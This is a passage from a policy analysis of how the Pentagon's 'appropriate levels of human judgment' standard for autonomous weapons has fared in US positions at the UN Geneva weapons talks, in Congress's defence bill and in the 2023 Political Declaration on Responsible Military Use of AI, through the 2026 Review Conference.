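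The bill has moved slowly. The committee approved it in June by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against the whole bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the Iran war. On 23 July, Senate leaders withdrew a motion to take it up. By 6 October the two chambers were working to reconcile their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House committee's version would instead have the Pentagon extend its policies to software that helps plan attacks. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put robust limits in the final text, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

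Congress usually finishes the act in December, and no final version appears to have become law by early that month. The negotiators could keep the Senate's wording, reduce it to a report, or drop it.

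## The standard in US papers at the UN weapons talks

The United States has submitted papers on autonomous weapons to the expert group in Geneva since 2017, but most of them don't contain the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase appears in the August 2018 paper on human-machine interaction and in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. In both, the United States used it to describe Pentagon policy and didn't ask anyone else to adopt it. The phrase doesn't appear in the other US working papers of 2017 to 2019 on using these weapons lawfully, or in the two main texts the United States wrote with allies in 2022 and 2023.

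"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is a design requirement in Pentagon policy, and three senior officials check that it is met before the Pentagon develops or fields certain weapons. The United States has mostly presented measures for meeting the standard, such as testing, training and clear displays, to the Geneva talks as good ways to follow existing law.

### American papers from 2017 to 2021

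The 2017 Department of Defense paper has the same title as the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, but does not include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does quote the directive's rule that people who use these weapons must follow the law of war. The closest it comes to the standard is in a passage on displays, where the United States recommended the directive's interface rules as a "best practice" because they "assist operators in making accurate judgments regarding the use of force".

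The United States also told the group that rigorous testing is "not required by the law of war as such". A Pentagon program manager who skips the tests for a radar-hunting munition therefore breaks the directive. In the American view, a foreign government that buys the same munition and skips the tests breaks no rule on testing, though it ignores good advice. That government might still break the law later, for instance if its commanders launched the munition without knowing what it was likely to hit.

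The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, submitted in April 2018, mentions human judgment only in passing, as something analysts have more time for when software searches drone video for them. The paper argues that autonomy can protect civilians. One of its examples is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper also quotes the directive's time limit on engagements, which comes directly after the sentence on judgment in the 2012 text. But it presents the limit as a safety feature, similar to a shell's self-destruct mechanism, and doesn't connect it with human judgment.

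The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) discusses judgment more fully, again without using the phrase. It describes three uses of autonomous functions. An operator can choose an enemy missile site and fire a missile that recognizes the site and steers itself there, which raises hardly any new legal questions. A sensor can assess a potential target while the operator makes the decision. Or a commander can activate a weapon that selects targets nobody knew about beforehand, as a defensive system does when it shoots down incoming rockets.

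The United States wrote that when a machine only advises, the lawfulness of relying on it depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight the operator gives to other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. An immediate strike wouldn't be reasonable if the machine produces many false alarms, the context contradicts its output, and there is no hurry. In that case, the operator should look for more information first. The directive contains no such test. The test also applies to sensors separate from the weapon, such as a radar that locates enemy artillery, so it covers the kind of targeting software that the directive probably leaves out. But it is one government's reading of the law in a working paper, and nobody is responsible for checking that officers apply it.

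The paper compares using autonomous weapons against previously unknown targets to laying anti-tank mines. A commander who mines a mountain pass has no particular tank in mind, but can comply with the principle of distinction by intending to attack any enemy tanks that come through. The United States applies the same reasoning to weapons that select their own targets, provided they are reliable enough. It adds that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, so planners could treat the launch of many munitions as a single attack.

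In 2020 the United States turned much of this into draft conclusions for the group to adopt. Its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) takes the directive's rules on testing, training and interfaces and changes "shall" to "should". For example, interfaces should be clear so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions in engaging targets". A US statement from the same month, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), urged the group to compile good practices under more of its guiding principles, including the one on accountability. For accountability, it suggested a clear chain of command and a system of military discipline, both of which any professional army already has.

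UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another set of American proposals among the documents for 2021, along with a joint paper by the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. That December the US delegation proposed a non-binding code of conduct as the way forward.

### The texts written with allies

In 2022, the same six countries (Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) went further by proposing a set of *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* for all the convention's members to affirm. Its closest equivalent to the directive's sentence is that following the law requires that "human beings make certain judgements in good faith", based on the information they have at the time. The six took this from a conclusion that the whole expert group had accepted in 2019, so other members were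 unlikely to object to it.

The 2022 sentence applies to people already using a weapon, while the directive's sentence applies to the people who build it. For builders, the 2022 text lists good practices that "can strengthen compliance" with the law. Some closely follow the directive, such as training that helps operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. Governments would "intend to" implement the list "as appropriate", which here describes how much of the list a government chooses to carry out rather than the level of judgment, as in the directive.

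In March 2023 the group of six submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*, and Poland joined them in a later revision. The text looks much more like a treaty, and it would prohibit designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, or to carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm or for which their commanders and operators would not be responsible. States could develop autonomous weapons only if the effects "are capable of being anticipated and controlled" as the principles of distinction and proportionality require.

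The word "judgment" does not appear in the seven articles. Some form of "control" appears six times, in phrases such as "otherwise enhance control". Most of these uses concern control over a weapon's effects, targets or running time, and none requires an operator to steer it. The wording is still odd for a government that has spent years telling the same meeting to prefer "judgment". Judgment comes up only in an annex of earlier conclusions, one of which is that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that people use these weapons lawfully.

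Some of the prohibitions are narrower than they look. The one on excessive harm covers only a weapon that would cause it "invariably", so it would not prohibit a weapon that did so in nine attacks out of ten, though using the weapon in those nine would be unlawful. The article on proportionality forbids an attack when the commander "has assessed" that the harm will be excessive. Read literally, this does not cover a commander who never made an assessment. Another sentence lists what commanders "should" consider, and the existing law on proportionality still applies, but little remains of the directive's concern with whether anyone was in a position to exercise judgment.

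Under Article 7, the articles clarify existing law and recommend ways to follow it, but they "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". The word "must" in an article either restates a duty that the six countries think states already have or gives advice in firm language.

### One rule on its way from the Pentagon to Geneva

The change is clearest in the limits on how long and over how wide an area a weapon may operate, because the United States has put these limits in nearly every kind of document.

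| Text | What it provides on time and area | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Directive, 2012 | Weapons finish an engagement in the time their users intend, or else stop or ask an operator | Order to the department |
| Paper on humanitarian benefits, 2018 | Quotes the directive's rule | Example of a way to reduce risk to civilians |
| *Principles and Good Practices*, 2022 | Measures against unintended engagements "can include" limits on duration, area and scale | Good practice |
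| Directive, January 2023 | Adds limits on area and other constraints | Order to the department, checked in the senior review |
| Draft articles, March 2023 | States should consider possible features "such as" limits on duration, area and scale | Creates no legal obligation |

The last two texts came out less than seven weeks apart, so neither changing technology nor a new administration can explain the difference between them.

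If the software of the munition with a 40-minute window lets it keep searching at minute 41 without new input from an operator, the munition fails the directive, and the three officials should refuse to let formal development begin. Under the draft articles, a government would have to consider whether to include a timer. It could decide against one and still follow that paragraph's recommendation, as long as it could anticipate and control the munition's effects in some other way. A government might have sensible reasons to omit a timer from a long-range weapon meant for use over open ocean.

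The draft articles also leave out two parts of the directive's rule. They don't tie the limits to what the commander and operator intended. They mention self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms for when the weapon reaches those limits, but not the option of going back to a person for a new decision, which is the part most closely connected with judgment. They do add the scale of the operation and the types of target to the features a state might limit, and they recommend measures against automation bias, which the directive doesn't mention by name.

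The United States hasn't explained why it doesn't propose its own phrase to other governments. Part of the reason may be that six or seven governments had to agree on the joint texts, and each has its own vocabulary. The phrase would also be less useful abroad. Inside the Pentagon, somebody has to sign a document confirming that a weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgment. The expert group has no power to inspect or refuse a weapon, so each state would decide for itself what was appropriate. With a rule about timers or training, a state would at least know what to look at. The United States also has a legal reason, since it maintains that the law already demands human judgment in applying distinction, proportionality and precautions. Asking states to accept a design duty on top of that would come close to admitting that existing law lacks one.

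### The argument over a treaty

The American case against a treaty starts from the claim, in the 2017 paper, that the law of war is already "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. The fullest version is in the 2024 submission, where the United States argued roughly as follows:

1. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon.
2. It doesn't forbid weapons that select their own targets, and states have used some, such as Aegis, for decades without legal controversy.
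3. New bans could hold back more accurate weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more.
4. States haven't yet worked out in detail how the existing rules apply, so they can't know whether there are gaps.
5. They should therefore clarify the existing rules first, and only then decide whether they need new ones.

In its conclusion, the United States wrote that it did not believe "the time is right" to negotiate a binding instrument. It offered the draft articles as the best way to find out whether new law was warranted.

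Supporters of a treaty accept the first claim. Human Rights Watch (2021) writes that states agree that this body of law applies but disagree about whether it is adequate. Treaty supporters mainly dispute the last two steps. The ICRC argues that states need new rules to "clarify and specify" how the law applies to these weapons, and that binding rules would bring legal certainty and stability. It also fears that, without such rules, the way armies develop and use autonomous weapons will gradually erode the protections people have now.

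This reply is strong because the two sides agree on so much. The six countries wrote the draft articles to clarify the law, so they must think it needs clarifying. If the articles only restate duties that states already have, a state would give up little by signing them as a treaty, and it would gain a text it could hold its enemies to. The United States could answer that a treaty fixes one reading of the law before anyone knows how the technology will develop. That objection is reasonable for a rule on interfaces but much weaker for a ban on designing weapons to target civilians.

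The US government has better grounds for suspecting that negotiations would go beyond clarifying existing law. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be new law. The directive allows these weapons if senior officials approve them, and the draft articles would allow them if the weapons could distinguish fighters from civilians well enough. A government that wants to keep that option has a reason to avoid treaty talks even if it fully accepts the existing rules.

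The third step depends on what a treaty would contain. A ban on all weapons that select targets would prohibit ship defences and some of the more accurate missiles. Limits on the time and area in which such weapons operate would not prohibit them, and the United States already imposes those limits on itself.

### Votes and drafts in 2025 and 2026

The United States had been willing to accept softer language. In October 2022 it joined a statement at the General Assembly that, the Arms Control Association reported, backed "principles, good practices, limitations and constraints" and mentioned "internationally agreed rules and limits". It also voted for a 2023 resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and it wrote its 2024 submission in response to that request.

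By 2025 the US position had hardened. That autumn 156 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on the convention's members to complete a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The United States voted against it. Two months earlier, 42 states had told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its working draft, known as the rolling text.

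The rolling text combined the two rival nouns in its proposed standard, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". This included the American word, "judgment", and "context-appropriate" is close to what the United States means by "appropriate". American delegates still opposed it in March of both 2025 and 2026, repeating that existing law doesn't require such a standard, Mako and Al-Thani write for the Lieber Institute. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind at the 2026 session.

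The replacement that the United States proposed in March 2026, "good faith human judgement and care", draws more on its Geneva papers than on the directive's main sentence. In 2017 it had already argued that a commander's decision should be judged by whether the commander acted in good faith on the information available. The 2022 principles refer to judgments made "in good faith", and the draft articles require good faith and due diligence from anyone who relies on a weapon's autonomous functions. The directive's counterpart to "care" is in its paragraph about people who use weapons. Mako and Al-Thani report that the US delegates also repeated the standard about designing weapons to allow appropriate judgment. The delegates did not, however, propose it as the text for other states to adopt.

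The United States could consistently refuse "*human* control" even though it had accepted a need for "control" three years before. The expert group adopted its 2023 report by consensus, including the conclusion that control with regard to weapon systems "is needed to uphold compliance" with the law of war. The United States quoted that line in 2024 without complaint and added that software and autonomous functions can provide the control, so the control need not be human. This reading also fits the chair's September 2026 wording, "control and human judgment", since a well-programmed munition could then supply the control by itself.

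On 4 September, the last day of the session, diplomats were still unsure of a result. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that US and Russian opposition might prevent agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus that day, its chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The report contains a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states agreed on points a future document could include but not on whether it would be binding. The United States could let the report pass without dropping its objection to a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of having tried to weaken the text (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

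### The November Review Conference

The question of a treaty then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Delegates had to decide whether to start negotiations and whether the outcome should be legally binding. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose binding rules from the first day. Edwards writes that, by the campaign's count, 130 countries support a binding instrument and about a dozen oppose one.

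The convention's members act by consensus, so decisions don't depend on numbers like these. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

Supporters of a treaty can still pursue one outside the convention. Before the previous review conference, in 2021, Human Rights Watch urged states to do this if they couldn't get a mandate to negotiate within it, and the General Assembly can start a process by majority vote. The United States wrote in 2024 that it was "strongly opposed" to parallel efforts that would undermine the expert group, and argued that talks without all the interested states, or without consensus, could lead to fragmentation. Its warning about absent states has some merit, since a treaty on autonomous weapons would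 do much less for civilians if the countries that build the most advanced ones stayed out, but the United States would itself be one of the countries deciding whether to stay out.

States negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW after talks there stalled, and the United States never joined it. The 2018 US paper on humanitarian benefits nevertheless cites the treaty twice as evidence that self-destruct mechanisms and better target detection protect civilians.

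## The standard in the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is a short list of good practices that the United States wrote and then invited other governments to endorse. Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, launched it in The Hague on 16 February 2023, at the end of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea had organized. The declaration has no legal force. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary for West Point's Lieber Institute, write that it neither changes nor adds to states' legal obligations. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the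 declaration.

The United States launched the declaration three weeks after the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09. In Geneva it had used "appropriate levels of human judgment" only to describe its own policy, but the first version of the declaration invited other states to endorse the phrase. The revised version, which the State Department released in November 2023, no longer contained it.

### What happened to "human judgment"

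Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the 12 measures in the February version of the declaration. One is that governments should make sure the people who develop, deploy or use military AI take "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". A Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), links the phrase to the Pentagon's new directive and reports that Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define "appropriate".

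The February measure differed somewhat from the directive's standard, which is about how engineers design weapons. The measure was about how people behave, and it covered every kind of military AI, including non-weapons such as payroll software. It was also stricter in one way, because it called on states to ensure that people *exercise* judgment, not merely that weapons allow it. Its wording is closer to the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

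The two versions treat the human role as follows:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Military operations | Use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control" | Same words |
| People who develop, deploy or use AI | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Training | People should be able to make "context-informed judgments" | People should be able to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and resist automation bias |
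| Senior officials | Oversee all AI with high-consequence applications | "Effectively and appropriately" oversee AI with such applications |
| Nuclear weapons | "Maintain human control and involvement" | No mention |
| AI that misbehaves | Build in the ability to disengage or deactivate it | Adopt appropriate safeguards, for example disengaging or deactivating it |

The drafters deleted the phrase about human judgment and left "appropriate care" to stand alone. The reference to the chain of command was not a replacement, since it was already in the February preamble. In the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the word "human" appears three times, once in the passage on the chain of command and twice in the definitions of AI and autonomy.

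The idea of judgment remains in the measure on training. Steene and Jenks read that measure as requiring operators and commanders to make context-informed judgments, and they describe automation bias as agreeing with a machine "reflexively or thoughtlessly". The same concern appears in the 2018 US paper, which describes an operator who approves strikes by reflex. But placing the idea under training weakens it, because a state could teach its crews to question a machine's recommendations and then give them software that allows three seconds for each one. "Appropriate care" doesn't clearly solve this problem, because a developer can test a program very carefully and still leave its users no real decision.

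Neither American officials nor the endorsing states appear to have publicly explained the deletion. Steene and Jenks comment on every paragraph of the final text without mentioning it. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, compares the two versions and attributes most of the edits to negotiation over individual words, but doesn't mention the deletion.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons may partly explain why the declaration leaves out the US phrase, though this is a guess. Austria, which endorsed the declaration, argues in those talks that the law of war already implies human control and judgment, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. A government with that view might not want to endorse a text that used the American wording. Another guess is that the drafters decided "levels of human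 judgment" made little sense in a declaration that also covers uses of AI such as payroll software.

### The nuclear clause

Under another February measure, states should keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons. The United States therefore used both competing terms in one document, "control" for nuclear decisions and "judgment" for everything else. Its usual objection to "control", that a machine may carry out a person's decision better than the person could by hand, is weak when the decision is whether to start a nuclear war.

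Depp writes that many signatories were reluctant to agree to constraints on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimize the weapons. The clause was dropped because of this opposition to nuclear weapons, not because any state wanted machines to launch them.

The United States also pursued the pledge outside the declaration. It had already made one jointly with France and the United Kingdom, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, urged China and Russia to make similar statements, Fox News reported. That November, China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons (Scharre and Depp 2026). Dropping the clause from the declaration probably had little effect, since few of its endorsers have nuclear weapons.

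The states removed only one of the 12 measures entirely, the nuclear clause. They moved another, on continuing discussions, to a list of commitments at the end, which left ten measures. The final text still includes that pledge, though Depp thought the states had abandoned it. The moved version omits a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI.

### What carried over from the directive

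Steene and Jenks give the directive's senior review as an example of how a state could carry out the declaration's measure on senior officials. The review gives each of three specified officials a veto, while under the declaration unnamed senior officials only "oversee" development and deployment. A defence minister who received a yearly briefing could claim to oversee both. But the measure covers more than the review, because it applies to any AI whose use could have serious consequences, including the semi-autonomous weapons and supervised ship defences that the directive exempts from review.

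The declaration's measures on testing keep the directive's general idea but lose most of its detail. States should test AI rigorously throughout its life and make sure that systems that keep learning don't lose critical safety features. Steene and Jenks add that testing should be stricter where failure would be worse. The directive also requires testing against an enemy who adapts, but the declaration doesn't mention this. A state could test its radar-hunting munition on a range with no decoys or jamming and argue that the testing was appropriate.

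The Declaration's training measure is almost the same as the directive's, but it also names automation bias. The rule that defence personnel should be able to audit how developers built a system is also almost unchanged. The measure on "explicit, well-defined uses" resembles the directive's requirement to document a weapon's intended use. Steene and Jenks connect this measure with testing, since testers can examine a system properly only if they know what it is for.

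The Declaration's provision on the ability to disengage systems became weaker between February and November. The February version would have been awkward to apply to a munition that nobody can contact after launch. The November version lists disengagement only as an example of a safeguard, so a strict time limit might be enough instead.

The declaration omits several of the directive's most specific rules. It does not set limits on time or area, require displays that operators can readily understand, or require a demonstration before fielding that crews can exercise judgment with the weapon. These rules make the directive's vague sentence on human judgment somewhat testable, and a government can endorse the declaration without adopting any of them.

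### Software that only recommends targets

The declaration covers far more than weapons. Steene and Jenks stress that the term "military AI capabilities" is "not a euphemism" for autonomous weapons and includes systems for decision support, intelligence analysis, recruiting and payroll. The declaration's definition of AI also covers "generating recommendations" and work that stays "purely in the digital realm".

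The declaration therefore covers a program such as the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets but does not fire on them, although Directive 3000.09, on its most natural reading, does not. The declaration also covers AI in cyber operations, which the directive excludes. Its measures suit a program like Maven fairly well. They call for senior officials to oversee the program, for developers to define its uses, and for the staff who approve its recommendations to be trained to know when to doubt them. If some Central Command staff did trust Maven too much before the Minab strike, they made the kind of mistake that the training measure is meant to prevent.

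The declaration applies more widely than the directive but has much less force, because governments have only made a political promise to follow it, while Pentagon officials are under orders to follow the directive.

### Endorsements and the working groups

By late October 2023 the United States had still announced no endorsing states for the declaration, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsers, just over 30 states, on 1 November. By March 2024 there were 54, including the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

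Most of America's close allies in Europe and Asia signed, along with less obvious states such as Libya and Malawi. China and Russia did not. Depp also listed India, Pakistan and Israel among the absentees in March 2024, as well as two states that host or work closely with US forces, Norway and the Philippines. (Israel endorsed the declaration later.)

Representatives of 60 countries, 14 of them observers that hadn't endorsed the declaration, met near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported that the agenda drew heavily on Pentagon practice and included a presentation of the Pentagon's online toolkit for responsible AI. Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, said the aim was to ensure that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

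The participants set up three working groups:

- **Assurance**, under the United States and Bahrain, took the measures on defined uses, testing and safeguards.
- **Accountability**, under Canada and Portugal, took training, auditable documentation and "appropriate care".
- **Oversight**, under Austria, took legal reviews, senior officials and unintended bias.

The United States thus chose the technical measures and left the ones closest to human judgment to others. Mortelmans said the United States had a "particular comparative advantage" in the technical areas. The full group planned to meet again in 2025, but no second plenary appears to have taken place, and the working groups don't appear to have published any results.

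### After the change of administration

The process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States doesn't appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, and it doesn't need to, because the declaration isn't a treaty. That summer the State Department merged its arms control bureau, which had run the process, with its nonproliferation bureau, as DiNanno (2026) told senators. The merger is consistent with the process having stopped, but it doesn't prove that anyone decided to end it.

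American diplomats still use the declaration's vocabulary. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered at the UN that October, they claimed to "set the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". They didn't mention the declaration, and called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies counterproductive.

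The United States also voted that autumn against a resolution on military AI, after supporting its predecessor in 2024. Just Security reports that it objected to "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The resolution's main practical step was three days of informal talks in Geneva. In the final vote in December, 167 states supported the resolution and five opposed it: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

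The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its non-binding outcome document affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, testing and training, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The declaration the United States had launched three years earlier already contained nearly all of this. But only 35 of the 85 states present signed the new document at first. The United States did not, though it had endorsed the documents of both previous summits. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, which still did not include the United States or China.

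Since much of the content was familiar, the refusal probably reflects hostility to international commitments on AI more than a change of mind about testing or training. Several attendees also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies for the low number of signatures. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, suggest that the summits could take over some of the training and advice that the declaration's process once provided. Middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea would lead that work without the United States.

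### Did it spread a norm or get in the way of a treaty?

Kahn (2024) makes the best case for the declaration in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that lowers the risk of war by making each side more open about what it is doing. Such measures accumulated during the Cold War, from the Washington–Moscow hotline to the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and together they shaped how the superpowers behaved. Kahn argues that the declaration could begin a similar series for military AI. She also thinks the United States missed an opportunity after 2012 by not urging other countries to adopt policies like Directive 3000.09.

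The hotline and the 1972 agreement were between rivals, whereas neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration. Depp, who also supports the declaration, concedes that talking only to governments that already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm". A written norm is still of some use to a small military with no AI policy, which can copy a list that others have negotiated.

Campaigners for a treaty saw the declaration as a rival. According to the journal's note, a Stop Killer Robots official called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder, calling it a "positive signal" but an inadequate response to the risks. Bruun and colleagues write that the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military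 AI also recorded the view that initiatives outside the UN risk fragmentation. The United States had made the same argument against treaty talks outside the expert group.

These objections reflect a fear that a government can endorse ten mild principles, look responsible, and then feel less pressure to accept binding rules. That is plausible, but the record offers little support for it. At least a dozen of the endorsing states listed by the U.S. State Department (2023), including Germany, Ireland and Spain, were among the 42 that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Their statement left open whether the result should be binding, so it doesn't prove that they wanted a treaty, but endorsing the declaration hadn't convinced them that further talks were unnecessary. JURIST attributed the lack of a treaty mandate at the November 2026 Review Conference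 to opposition from Russia, which never endorsed the declaration, and from the United States, which had opposed a treaty long before it wrote the declaration.

There is just as little evidence that the declaration spread the American standard. The United Kingdom endorsed it in 2023, yet its military's November 2024 rules call for "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison on the Australian Army's website The Cove. Wider British doctrine uses "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States has resisted for a decade. NATO's phrase, "appropriate levels of judgment and care", is much closer to the Pentagon's AI principles, but NATO adopted it in 2021, before the declaration.

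The declaration's practices may have spread further than the phrase. A researcher could test this by counting the endorsing states that have since given senior officials oversight of high-consequence AI or begun training crews about automation bias. The endorsers promised to "release appropriate information" about how they were carrying out the measures but set no deadline or format, and no one appears to be collecting the information.
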